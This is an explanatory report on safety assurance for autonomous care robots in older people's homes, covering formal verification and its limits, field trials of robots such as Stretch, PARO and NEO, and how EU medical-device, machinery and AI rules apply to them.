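# Safety constraints and formal assurance for autonomous care robots in older people's homes

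## What assurance means for a robot that helps an older person at home

A care robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts to help a person with daily living, by speaking, moving objects or touching the person. Some care robots watch for falls or remind people to take tablets, and others fetch a glass of water. Research examples include a robot arm that helps a person put on a jacket, and ALMI, a mobile robot with an arm that supports a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that such a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use.

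### Why a home differs from a factory

Much of the safety of factory robots comes from keeping them apart from people. A fence keeps people out of the arm's reach, trained staff start and reset the machine, and the layout stays as the engineers set it up. ISO 10218-1, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robots, applies only to industrial environments and excludes healthcare robots (ISO, 2025).

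A care robot cannot keep its distance from someone it is dressing, and a home has few of a factory's other safeguards. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compares private homes with care homes, where staff are usually on site. A private home has no such staff and very little technical help, and there are often long gaps between visits from family or carers. Floor plans, lighting and clutter differ from one home to the next and change over time. Pets and visitors come and go, and background noise makes speech recognition less reliable. The user may have poor hearing or sight, or some cognitive decline. They may not hear a spoken warning to step back or, if they have dementia, may not remember what the emergency stop button does.

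Handing control to a human is a weak remedy even where a human is available. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to steady the steering of an autonomous car after taking over. Those drivers were already in their seats, while a daughter who gets a phone alert across town is much further from the controls.

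Frailty also affects whether engineers can reuse figures from other machines. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the standard for non-medical robots outside industry, relies on older standards for figures such as the speed at which parts of the body approach a machine. In a footnote, it tells readers to consider whether such figures suit elderly people.

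### The vocabulary

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which everyday speech runs together. A hazard is a potential source of harm. *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (Warren Forensics, 2022) quotes the general machine-safety standard ISO 12100, which defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to the entry *risk* in Electropedia (2013), the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. A robot arm reaching across a kitchen table is a hazard, and a broken wrist is harm. The risk is small while the person sits in another room and larger when she leans over the table. It is larger still if her bones are brittle, because the same knock does more damage.

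*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), a study of what residents, care staff and others expect of such robots, divides safety into physical and psychological safety. A robot that startles someone every night harms them psychologically even if it never touches them.

The other terms describe what engineers demand of the robot, how they check it, and which parts keep it within bounds.

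| Term | Meaning | Example in a home |
|---|---|---|
| Safety constraint | A condition the robot must never break | The gripper never presses on the person's arm above a set force |
| Requirement | A written statement of what the robot shall do, precise enough to check | "If the hob stays on for ten minutes in an empty kitchen, the robot shall alert the person within 30 seconds" |
| Assurance case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | A file that argues, from spill tests and speed limits, that the robot may carry hot tea in a flat without steps |
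| Formal verification | Mathematical proof or exhaustive checking that a model of a system has a stated property | A proof that the modelled robot never drives forward while someone stands in its path |
| Model checking | Automatic search of every state a model can reach for a violation of a property | A search through every order of doorbell, telephone and fall for one in which no call for help follows |
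| Temporal logic | A notation for statements about order and time | □(fall → ◇call): always, if a fall happens, a call eventually follows |
| Learned policy | A controller whose mapping from sensor readings to actions comes from training on data, not from handwritten rules | A neural network that guides a spoon to the mouth after training on recorded meals |
| Runtime monitor | Software that checks requirements while the robot works and triggers a response when one is at risk | A program that notices a low battery before a lift and keeps the lift from starting |
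| Safety filter | A component that alters or blocks a controller's action before it breaks a safety constraint | A component that cuts the arm's speed near the person's face |

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy in which evidence supports the lowest claims, and those support higher ones, up to a single top claim. When the top claim concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim for an autonomous system into one claim that the system is safe within the conditions its makers defined and another that it stays safe outside those conditions, where it might find itself if a grandchild leaves toys across the hall. Their guidance assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, so someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and for whom, before the argument can begin.

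### The layers of a care robot

Most care robots have four layers, and the means of checking differ from one to the next.

The robot's sensing system turns light, sound and pressure into statements such as "person on sofa". No proof can establish that the robot will recognise someone lying under a blanket on camera, because nobody can specify every image that could show this. Engineers instead test the system and measure its error rate. That rate holds only for conditions like those in the test, and if a sensor drifts slowly, its readings can still look plausible as they become less accurate.

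Task decisions determine what the robot does next. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, studied Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, in a furnished test house. The robot chose its actions using 31 default rules of the form "if the tray is raised and empty, lower it". Because such rules are finite and explicit, a model checker can search their consequences exhaustively. Proof is most useful at this layer, but if a learned policy makes the decisions, there are no such rules to search.

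Motion control converts an instruction such as "go to the sofa" into wheel and joint movements, and engineers can prove things about it if they simplify the physics. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that builds and checks mathematical proofs, to verify that a ground robot keeps its distance from fixed and moving obstacles. The prover carried out 85% of the steps automatically. Skin, cloth and a stiff shoulder are much harder to describe in equations, so contact with them calls for physical tests.

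Hardware stops include brakes, clutches, force limits and emergency switches. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, argues that force and collision protection should work independently of the task-planning software, and that this software should not be able to override it directly. Engineers can measure how quickly a brake acts and how hard the arm presses before it yields. The brake's measured delay has to be shorter than the time a hazard takes to become unrecoverable.

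The effects of wear, dust, and the habits a person forms over months with the robot appear only in use. Even after 300 lifts without injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one injury in 100 lifts at 95% confidence, assuming the lifts are independent and alike. A robot can also be unsafe when each of its four layers is sound, because a correct command to stop may reach the layer below too late.

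### Three claims behind a proof of safety

A headline such as "researchers prove care robot safe" usually rests on three separate claims:

- the model satisfies the property;
- the robot matches the model;
- the property is the right one.

Formal verification establishes only that the model satisfies the property. Hawkins and colleagues ask for separate grounds for the other two, and advise using formal methods cautiously and alongside testing.

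A small invented example shows how the claims come apart. A woman who is hard of hearing must take a tablet at five o'clock.

Suppose the engineers choose the property "at five the robot speaks a reminder", and a model checker confirms that every run of the model satisfies it. The model does not include power cuts, but one has set the real robot's clock an hour slow, so the robot does not match the model. The property is also wrong, because a spoken reminder does not prevent a missed dose if the older person cannot hear it.

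Now suppose the model matches the robot, including its clock and a rule that mutes the speaker during charging. The checker finds a run in which the robot is charging at five and stays silent, so the model violates the property, which is still as wrong as before.

Finally, they ask the woman what she wants and write a new property requiring that, by a quarter past five, the robot has her answer or has rung her daughter. This property is the right one, but the model violates it because it has no rule yet for making the call. The robot does not match the model either, because its microphone mistakes a voice on the television for her answer and the model leaves out this error.

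One property of this kind in the Care-O-bot study is that if the time is 5 p.m., the robot will eventually believe that medicine is due. The model checker found no violation, even in a version with more than four million states. The result assumes perfect sensors and covers only the robot's internal record, not whether the person hears a reminder or swallows a tablet. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, the property would still hold if the robot formed the belief at 8 p.m.

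Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, measured how far a robot's behaviour can differ from a model of it. Their robot, BERT 2, hands an object to a person and should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person's gaze, pull and hand position are right. They required 95% of handovers to succeed. The formal model gave a success rate of almost 100%. A first simulation gave 80% because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the object, which the formal model did not include. When ten volunteers tested the real robot, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded, which fell short of the requirement that the formal model had met.

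Putting the measured sensor error rates into the model barely changed the modelled success rate, because the modelled robot could reread each sensor until it got a good value, whereas the measured rates described errors per handover. With one reading per sensor, the modelled success rate fell to 90.0%, and adding grip failures and a rare software crash brought it to 88.0%. The model's agreement with the hundred handovers is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the team had tuned the model to those same handovers. Eight of the ten volunteers also had experience in robotics, and none reported a disability that would affect the task, so the figures are little guide to how handovers to a frail user would go.

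One property in the same experiment was flawed. The requirement read "if the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object", but the simulator's checking code treated "ready" as "the sensors report ready", which left out the cases in which the sensors were wrong. The simulated robot passed in all 446 cases that counted. When people watched the real robot and judged readiness for themselves, it passed in 88 of 98.

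In a home, both gaps can go unnoticed. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) describes a robot that serves a person with limited mobility in a flat, and assumes that the person asks for at most three feasible tasks in ten minutes. Someone with memory loss could repeat one request five times in that period. A runtime monitor can check for such mismatches between model and world, but it cannot check whether the property was worth proving. That depends on the choices people make when they write the property. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) turns requirements for a dressing robot into temporal logic and defines "high accuracy" in detecting possible collisions as a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot that misses one in ten would meet the requirement.

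### When doing nothing does harm

Verification engineers distinguish safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually does. A care robot needs both, since an unplugged robot satisfies every constraint of the form "the robot never strikes anyone" but cannot call for help after a fall. The names can mislead, because a requirement to eventually call for help is a liveness property even though the person's safety depends on it. That requirement also needs a deadline.

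Stopping can be dangerous in itself. A stationary arm can usually halt at once, but a robot that halts while it bears part of a person's weight may leave her half standing, with nothing to hold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a response that fits the task, such as lowering the load, retreating slowly or holding a stable support. It also proposes a measure that gives no credit for idleness:

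safe-success rate = trials that complete the task without an unacceptable violation ÷ all trials

A robot that refuses every request scores zero, but some of its failures are more serious than others. Failing to bring a glass of water is a safe failure if the person can get it herself or ask someone else, while failing to call for help after a fall is unsafe.

Designers therefore need to work out the disadvantages of caution. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) models a domestic robot that must avoid colliding with a person, keep its battery charged and still reach the person within a time limit. Lowering the robot's top speed makes a collision gentler but delays its arrival, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the person is waiting for.

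### The order of the work

Anyone who has to make a care robot safe, or judge whether it is, starts by describing what the robot does and how far it acts without a human. That description and the manufacturer's declared use largely determine which laws and standards apply. Engineers then identify hazards and turn them into requirements precise enough to check. Some of these limit force, speed and the risk of falls, and others limit what the robot sees, records and shares. Engineers can formally verify the decision rules before the robot enters a home, and runtime monitors check what it does once it is working there. Learned policies need separate bounds, and the robot needs a set response for when the person says no. An assessor can judge what the evidence as a whole supports only after these steps.

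## Robots in use and in trials, and how far each acts on its own

For safety work, it makes sense to sort care robots by what they can do to a person's body, because a robot that bears someone's weight can drop them, a risk that a robot that only talks does not pose. Some robots talk and give reminders, others also drive around and carry things, and a few touch or hold the person. Humanoids on sale for the home could eventually do all of this.

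Existing classifications are similar to this one. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) separates robots that help through social interaction from those that help physically, and groups machines for jobs such as disinfection as service robots. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also have a separate category for teleoperated robots, which a person steers from a distance. Describing control separately from the type of robot is clearer, because an operator can steer any type, and some robots switch between software and human control during a task.

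A robot acts autonomously when it senses and moves with nobody steering it. Under teleoperation, a person in the room or far away controls its movements. Scripted behaviour is fixed in advance, such as playing a recorded message when a door opens. A robot can be both autonomous and scripted. For example, it may find its own way from the charger to the sofa and then play a recorded sentence.

### What the sales figures count

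Sales statistics give almost no idea of how many care robots work in homes. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before. These are mainly domestic robots for the mass market, and the federation gives no separate figure for home care robots. Sales of medical robots rose by 19%, mainly because of surgical robots.

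The federation also counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) sold worldwide in 2025 for commercial and professional use. Most current applications are specialised and often need a human operator. The federation draws all these figures from a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry.

### Robots that talk and remind

O'Brien (2026) writes in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, an Associated Press report, that the nearest thing many older people have to a care robot, apart from vacuum cleaners, is a voice assistant such as Alexa. ElliQ is a swivelling tabletop machine designed for companionship. PARO looks like a baby harp seal, and Hyodol is a South Korean companion doll. None of them drives around or handles objects, so they can do harm mostly through what they say or fail to say, and through the attachment people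 form to them.

The Taiwanese news report *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (林, 2026) summarises a 2026 qualitative study of Hyodol users who live alone. Treating the doll as a person could give them emotional support, mental stimulation and a sense of autonomy, but the researchers also saw over-reliance, frustration and anxiety about the doll and its owner having to look after each other. A breakdown could distress a user who feels responsible for the doll, whereas a smart speaker's failure would only annoy its owner.

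Some of the larger trials have tested PARO, though in institutions. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* lists one with 91 people with dementia in six Dutch care facilities. The researchers alternated month-long phases of standard care with phases in which residents also had five 15-minute sessions with PARO. In Taiwan, 20 residents of four facilities had a PARO day and night for eight weeks, and researchers compared their depression, loneliness, quality of life and cognition before and after. The Dutch design is stronger because a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the robot's effect from other changes in those weeks. Neither trial shows how someone would fare alone with the robot at home.

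Home trials have been much smaller. *Applications of artificial intelligence in dementia research*, another review, describes a test of CompanionAble, a robot linked to a smart home, with five couples over two days. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) put a talking robot into the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. The robot ran daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of activities meant to keep the mind active. Participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, a higher share than is typical when caregivers lead the therapy. Technical faults limited use, and a week is too short to tell whether interest would last.

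The robot delivered the therapy autonomously, but family members often helped to start the sessions. Someone living alone would not have had that help. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) describes tests of an earlier prototype with five people with dementia and three professionals. The prototype frequently failed to understand what the people with dementia said. This is a nuisance in a therapy session, but a medication robot with the same fault could record "no" as "yes".

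### Robots that move around and carry things

Hello Robot, a company in Martinez, California, makes the Stretch robots, which have a wheeled base and a telescoping arm with a gripper. It launched Stretch 4 in May 2026 at $29,950. The company says Stretch robots have had more than a thousand users in 23 countries since 2020, but many of these users may not be people receiving care. According to *Is Silicon Valley ready to put robots in people’s homes?* (2026), a TechCrunch article, customers include AI researchers and firms testing the robot in data centres. The company expected to build 200 to 300 of the new model and had already sold the first run.

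The Stretch 4 robot is not yet on sale for individual use, according to Hello Robot's *Stretch Assist*, although the company's sales page, *Buy Stretch 4*, gives a usual delivery time of two to four weeks. A small number of people can try the robot at home, where the company's engineers and an occupational therapist work with them on the tasks they care about.

Stretch ships with limited autonomy, and its engineers want the user to stay in control. Keith Platt, who became quadriplegic in 2021, gives it spoken commands through a phone app. The robot drives itself to the part of his house he chooses, and he then controls it directly to handle objects. His first attempt to use it to serve himself a protein shake without help took almost two hours. With practice, he could drink the shake and put it back on the counter within a few minutes. Platt's account is not independent, because he has invested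 in Stretch's maker, Hello Robot, and sits on its board.

Henry Evans, who is also quadriplegic and does not speak, steers Stretch by controlling a laptop cursor with small head movements, according to the University of Illinois. Both men watch the arm as it works and can correct it. This is a safeguard as well as a convenience, but it depends on the user being able to follow what the robot is doing, which someone with advanced dementia may not be able to do.

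Lio, a Swiss wheeled robot with an arm, belongs to the same group but has been used mainly in care institutions, where staff are nearby.

### The New Hampshire pilot

The University of New Hampshire uses Stretch for much less than it can physically do. In Durham, Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, share a flat with a Stretch 4 they call Robbie. Brian has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and has dementia. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. The robot spends much of the day at a charging station between the kitchen and the bedroom and comes out several times. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, tells him to answer yes or no, and plays an exercise video on its screen if he agrees.

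The robot's programme, which hangs on the couple's wall, includes reminders about meals, medicine and the evening routine, and short washing prompts that start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom. None of the prompts O'Brien lists involves touching him. A typical Stretch 4 can fetch a water bottle and hold it out for someone to drink through a straw, but when the university demonstrated a robot bringing a drink, an engineer was operating it. 林 points out that the robot does not set Brian's care plan, judge his symptoms or change his medication. People do those tasks and handle any emergency.

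The National Institute on Aging, a US government research funder, is paying for the project with a $2.8 million grant, according to Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*.

The research team's paper, *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* (Arthanat, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains how the system works and reports on its first trials. Sensors on the robot and around the home detect where people are and whether the robot is on its charger. Software combines these readings with the time, a stored map and the family's instructions to describe the current situation, such as that the resident is in the living room, no alarm is active and it is time for morning exercise. A planner then determines whether to start one of the programmed services. If so, the robot follows a behaviour tree (a branching plan of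 actions and checks) and plays a recorded message or video. A separate module keeps checking that the other parts work.

The team calls the robot fully autonomous because nobody steers it. But people chose its services and recorded its messages beforehand, which makes what it will say much easier to predict than if a language model generated each sentence.

The university has described the robot as able to ensure that people comply with its prompts (UNH, 2026), which overstates what a talking machine can do. UNH had earlier explained that if a patient did not take their medicine after a few reminders, the robot would alert a caregiver elsewhere, who could step in. The reminder therefore works as a safeguard only if someone answers the alert.

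Five couples tried the system with the older Stretch 3 for one to six months. Three couples lived in a retirement facility and two in their own homes. In four couples, one partner had Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. The fifth couple, neither of whom had dementia, tested an early prototype. When severe dementia left a person barely able to respond, the team directed the prompts to the caregiver instead.

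The prompts differed from home to home. In one, the robot suggested that a man take a walk with his wife when the temperature rose above 65°F (18°C). In another, the family needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. One participant was at first interested in a daily reminder to wear the right shoes, but later found it intrusive because he already knew what to do.

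The researchers interviewed the couples every month and used Goal Attainment Scaling, in which participants set their own goals and score them from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2 (much better than expected). The scores reflect what matters to each household, but they cannot show how the same couples would have done without the robot, because the pilot had no comparison group and the families' own expectations set the scale. The team describes the work as an early feasibility study and plans a larger randomised trial with a standard set of prompts.

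UNH reports that participants praised the robot's reliability and ease of use, and says it needs no daily maintenance. Momotaz Begum, who leads the robot's technical development, was more cautious in November 2025, calling it "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". The robots also had early faults in docking and navigation. Both accounts can be true if the students did the upkeep instead of the families, but a commercial product would need someone else to do it.

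The choice of participants also limits the pilot's evidence on safety. The team excluded couples if the person needing care was non-compliant, or had a history of anger or aggression that put them or the equipment at risk, so the trial provides little evidence of how the robot performs with someone who resists it. Every participant lived with a spouse, who could notice a fault. The arm, lift and base of Stretch 4 move twice as fast as those on Stretch 3, so months of trouble-free use of the older robot would not establish that the newer one is safe.

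Brenda Marquis says the robot has saved her hours of work a day. She used to be afraid to leave Brian alone for long and had groceries delivered, but now she goes to the shop herself. This is a substantial benefit for a caregiver, though one couple's experience cannot show how common it would be. It also means the robot matters most when Brenda is out and nobody is there to notice if it misses a prompt or gets stuck in the hallway.

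### Robots that touch or bear weight

Care workers most want help with the tasks for which the evidence on robots is weakest. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a Kyung Hee University survey of 115 South Korean nursing home workers, who rated moving and transferring people as their heaviest work, at 72.3 points out of 100. The function they wanted most, at 39.1%, was walking support to prevent falls.

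The same university asked 104 people aged 65 or over, living in the community, what they wanted from the robots. The most common request, made by 32.7%, was for safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed. As for worries, 41.3% thought the robots would be hard to use, 31.7% mentioned robots touching their body, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit. Caregivers and older people may therefore want different robots, since a robot that reduces strain on a caregiver's back has to touch the older person, who may not want to be touched by it.

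*“赛博护工”走入养老场景* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, describes a toileting robot from Shenzhen for people who have trouble moving but know when they need the toilet. The user presses a button, the robot drives over, and the user sits on its built-in toilet. Afterwards it empties and cleans itself. It navigates with 15 sensors, none of them cameras. A low, wide base, locking wheels and mechanical legs hold it still while the user pushes up on it. The robot drives autonomously, but only when called, and users sit down and stand up themselves. The article is a product report and gives no trial results showing how often the robot stays in place when someone half falls onto it.

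Other machines in this group are still being researched. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University has presented a study of a feeding robot that spent a month in a home. Tamon Miyake works on humanoids that change a person's posture or help them dress at Waseda University in Japan, where the AIREC care humanoid is based. MIT's E-BAR, a wheeled prototype with handlebars, supports people as they stand up or sit down. All of these robots make physical contact with people who may be unable to pull away.

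### Humanoids for the home

The best-known humanoid on sale to households is 1X's NEO, which costs $20,000, or about $500 a month to rent. It is 5 ft 5 in (165 cm) tall, weighs just under 66 lb (30 kg) and can reportedly lift up to 154 lb (70 kg), according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. A machine that strong could hurt someone even without falling over. 1X presents it as a robot for housework such as folding laundry, but a frail buyer may well ask it to do more than housework.

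By June 2026, 1X had taken orders for all 10,000 robots it planned to build that year but had delivered none. Those orders exceed the number of full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, by the federation's count. According to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, the company had begun full production in Hayward, California, and planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year.

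Accounts differ on how much NEO does by itself. According to The Robot Report, 1X promised that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights, and that owners could book a company operator to guide it through chores it did not yet know. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* says that remote operators would carry out most tasks at launch, and that a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot found it slow and prone to errors and saw no autonomous action at all. A year later, in October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

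The evidence an assessor needs depends on what controls the arm. When an operator moves it, safety depends on the operator's training, their view of the room, and the delay in the connection. A later software update could let a learned policy control the same movement, and the evidence about the operator would then no longer apply.

### Public programmes in East Asia

China has the largest older population of the countries with such programmes. At the end of 2025, it had 323.38 million people aged 60 or over, 23.0% of its population. In a research report, the China Software Testing Center forecasts that the country's market for elderly care service robots will exceed 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in 2026, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). The forecast is of sales value and does not show how many robots work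 in private homes.

A government programme in Hefei has firmer numbers, but it uses sensors instead of robots. Since 2025 one district has fitted door sensors, smoke detectors and similar devices in the homes of more than 600 older people who live alone, most of them 80 or over. If a door has not moved for 24 hours, a community worker gets a phone alert. Relatives and officials are also part of the response chain. Staff handle around a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per resident every 50 days. A care robot that calls for help needs a similar chain of people to respond.

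South Korea's Ministry of Health and Welfare plans to move in stages from smart-home pilots to supplying care robots, with public support such as vouchers. Taiwan began renting out smart care devices under its long-term care scheme in July 2026. The first 17 approved products cover uses such as mobility, bathing, toileting and safety monitoring. A person can rent a device only after an assessor confirms that it suits them. In Japan, much of the work on robots that provide care by touch is still in laboratories such as Waseda's.

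### Failures and injuries on record

Published accounts of trouble with home robots mostly concern property damage and malfunctions. The owner of a San Francisco flat is suing the Bot Company, a startup that he says rented the flat to work on its robot. He alleges that the robot scratched furniture, broke appliances and chipped bathroom tiles. Mahi Shafiullah, a robotics researcher, recalls industrial robots in his laboratory punching through a plastic toy kitchen they were supposed to handle carefully. In 2024 UW CREATE, a University of Washington centre for accessible technology, described assistive robots as expensive and prone to shutting down, which is dangerous if someone is leaning on one.

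Neither O'Brien nor the TechCrunch article describes an injury to anyone living with a Stretch, but this is weak evidence of safety because so few people live with one. Five homes with a robot for up to six months add up to at most 30 robot-months. Even if no injuries occurred in that time, the true rate could be as high as one per ten robot-months at 95% confidence, assuming injuries occur independently and at a constant rate.

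Official databases cannot easily fill the gap. The US Food and Drug Administration's public database of adverse events covers medical devices, so a machine sold as a research platform or a housekeeper may never appear in it. Recall lists can also miss faults, because a research team can repair its own prototype without any public notice. Even with a complete list of injuries, calculating a rate would require the number of robots in use and the hours they worked. A useful record would also include near misses and note who or what was in control each time.

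| Robot | Contact with the person | Degree of autonomy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARO | The person strokes or holds it | Reacts by itself | Trials in care facilities, one with 91 people |
| Hyodol | The person can hold it | Speaks by itself | Qualitative study of users living alone, with both benefits and over-reliance |
| Therapy robot in *Co-STAR* | None needed | Runs sessions by itself, though relatives often help to start them | Nine people with dementia for one week |
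| Stretch in the New Hampshire pilot | None in the prompts described | Moves by itself and plays recorded messages | Five couples for one to six months, with no comparison group |
| Stretch under the user's control | Brings objects to the person, including to the mouth | Drives to a chosen place by itself, then the user steers | Accounts from individual users |
| Shenzhen toileting robot | Bears weight as the person sits and stands | Drives over when called and cleans itself | Product description in 科技日报 |
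| NEO | Possible, though 1X sells it for household chores | A few promised functions, with remote operators for most tasks | Press test with no autonomous action seen |

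## Working out which laws and standards apply

A care robot's legal position depends largely on what its manufacturer says it is for, which EU law calls its intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the evidence for this purpose includes the label, the instructions and the advertising. Advertising can count as much as the manual, so a company that advertises its medication robot as making sure patients follow their treatment is close to declaring a medical purpose, whatever the manual says.

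The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a declaration in 2012, in a dispute between two makers of equipment that records brain signals. Brain Products argued that its competitor BioSemi needed medical certification. The court held that equipment that measures brain activity is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

Suppose a company builds a robot with a wheeled base, an arm with a gripper, cameras, a microphone and Wi-Fi. It could sell the same robot to fetch objects, to remind people about medicines, to compensate for a disability by feeding or dressing someone, or to detect falls. The company has to work out whether the declared use is medical and, if not, whether the robot counts as machinery or as a household appliance. Only then can it tell which AI rules apply. Cybersecurity and liability law also apply.

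### When the robot is a medical device in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation covers products that a manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, or compensating for an injury or disability. It does not cover a robot sold only to fetch items such as cardigans for anyone who wants them, but it almost certainly covers one sold to feed people who cannot lift a spoon.

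It is less clear whether the Regulation covers medication reminders. A robot that repeats a schedule someone else entered does little more than an alarm clock and is probably not covered. If the robot advises skipping a tablet because the person seems drowsy, its software is a medical device because it gives information for a treatment decision.

Fall detection is the hardest of the four to classify. A manufacturer has a fair case that a plain alarm, which notices someone on the floor and phones a relative, is not a medical device because it responds to an accident. The case is weaker if the company says the robot recognises fainting or seizures, and there is no case if the robot analyses a person's walk to diagnose a disease.

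Medical devices fall into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves. For higher classes, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. EU guidance puts wheelchairs and patient hoists in class I, and a feeding arm would probably be in class I too. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher.

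This also affects the AI rules. The EU's AI Act treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk only if the product law requires a third party to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. An arm that feeds a resident could therefore avoid the high-risk duties as a class I device, even though software that only monitors how she walks could not. The classes were not designed for autonomous arms, and a manufacturer that takes the lighter route must still show that the arm is safe.

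A medical robot also has to meet machinery rules where it presents a mechanical hazard and those rules are more specific than the medical ones.

### Machinery or household appliance

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and driven by something other than human or animal effort. A robot arm on wheels clearly meets this definition. The Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

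The Regulation leaves out household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them, but it does not define "household appliance". A robot that only carries laundry might qualify, while one that steadies a person on the way to the bathroom is harder to call an appliance. Robotic household appliances may soon have their own safety standard. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) announces a German draft of this standard, IEC 63682, which was open for objections until 15 July 2026.

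Machinery built for research is also excluded, but only if it is for temporary use in laboratories. A prototype that spends six months in a couple's flat does not clearly qualify, even if a university owns the robot.

Most manufacturers of machinery assess their own products and then apply the CE marking. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the marking indicates that a product meets the health and safety requirements and can be traded freely within the EU. A buyer cannot tell from the marking whether anyone outside the company examined the robot.

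The Regulation makes outside assessment compulsory for six categories, which the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists. One category covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Another covers machines with such systems built in, but the notified body assesses only those systems.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance firm, points out that the Regulation gives no technical definition. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that learned during training and then stayed fixed. Most machine-learning products are fixed after training.

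Suppose a company trains a vision system to slow the robot's arm near a face, then freezes the system before sale. Under the narrow reading, the company can assess the system itself, but under the broad reading it needs a notified body. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrow reading. However, a frozen neural network is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, so the reason for outside scrutiny favours the broad reading. A company that guesses wrong might have to withdraw a robot people have come to depend on, so it makes sense to ask a notified body early.

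The company can sometimes avoid the problem through design. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that fulfils a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If a learned policy guides the spoon but a separate, conventional force limiter protects the mouth, the company can argue that the learned part performs no safety function. The argument fails if the limiter cannot handle every dangerous movement the policy might make.

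The European Commission can also add whole categories to the list. It weighs the probability and severity of harm, including whether the harm is reversible, and considers accidents and serious "close calls". Uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is one ground for requiring outside assessment of a category with a serious inherent risk. Care robots could qualify on that ground, but the Commission relies partly on accident data from member states, which are scarce because so few people own these robots.

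### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act of 2024 sets duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists by name, including emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

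The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex of product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A laws. For products under Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the product law is supposed to contain the technical requirements. The Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

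A manufacturer of a fetching robot should therefore need one assessment instead of two. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. From January 2027 the robot must in any case meet the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements, one of which is that a self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space.

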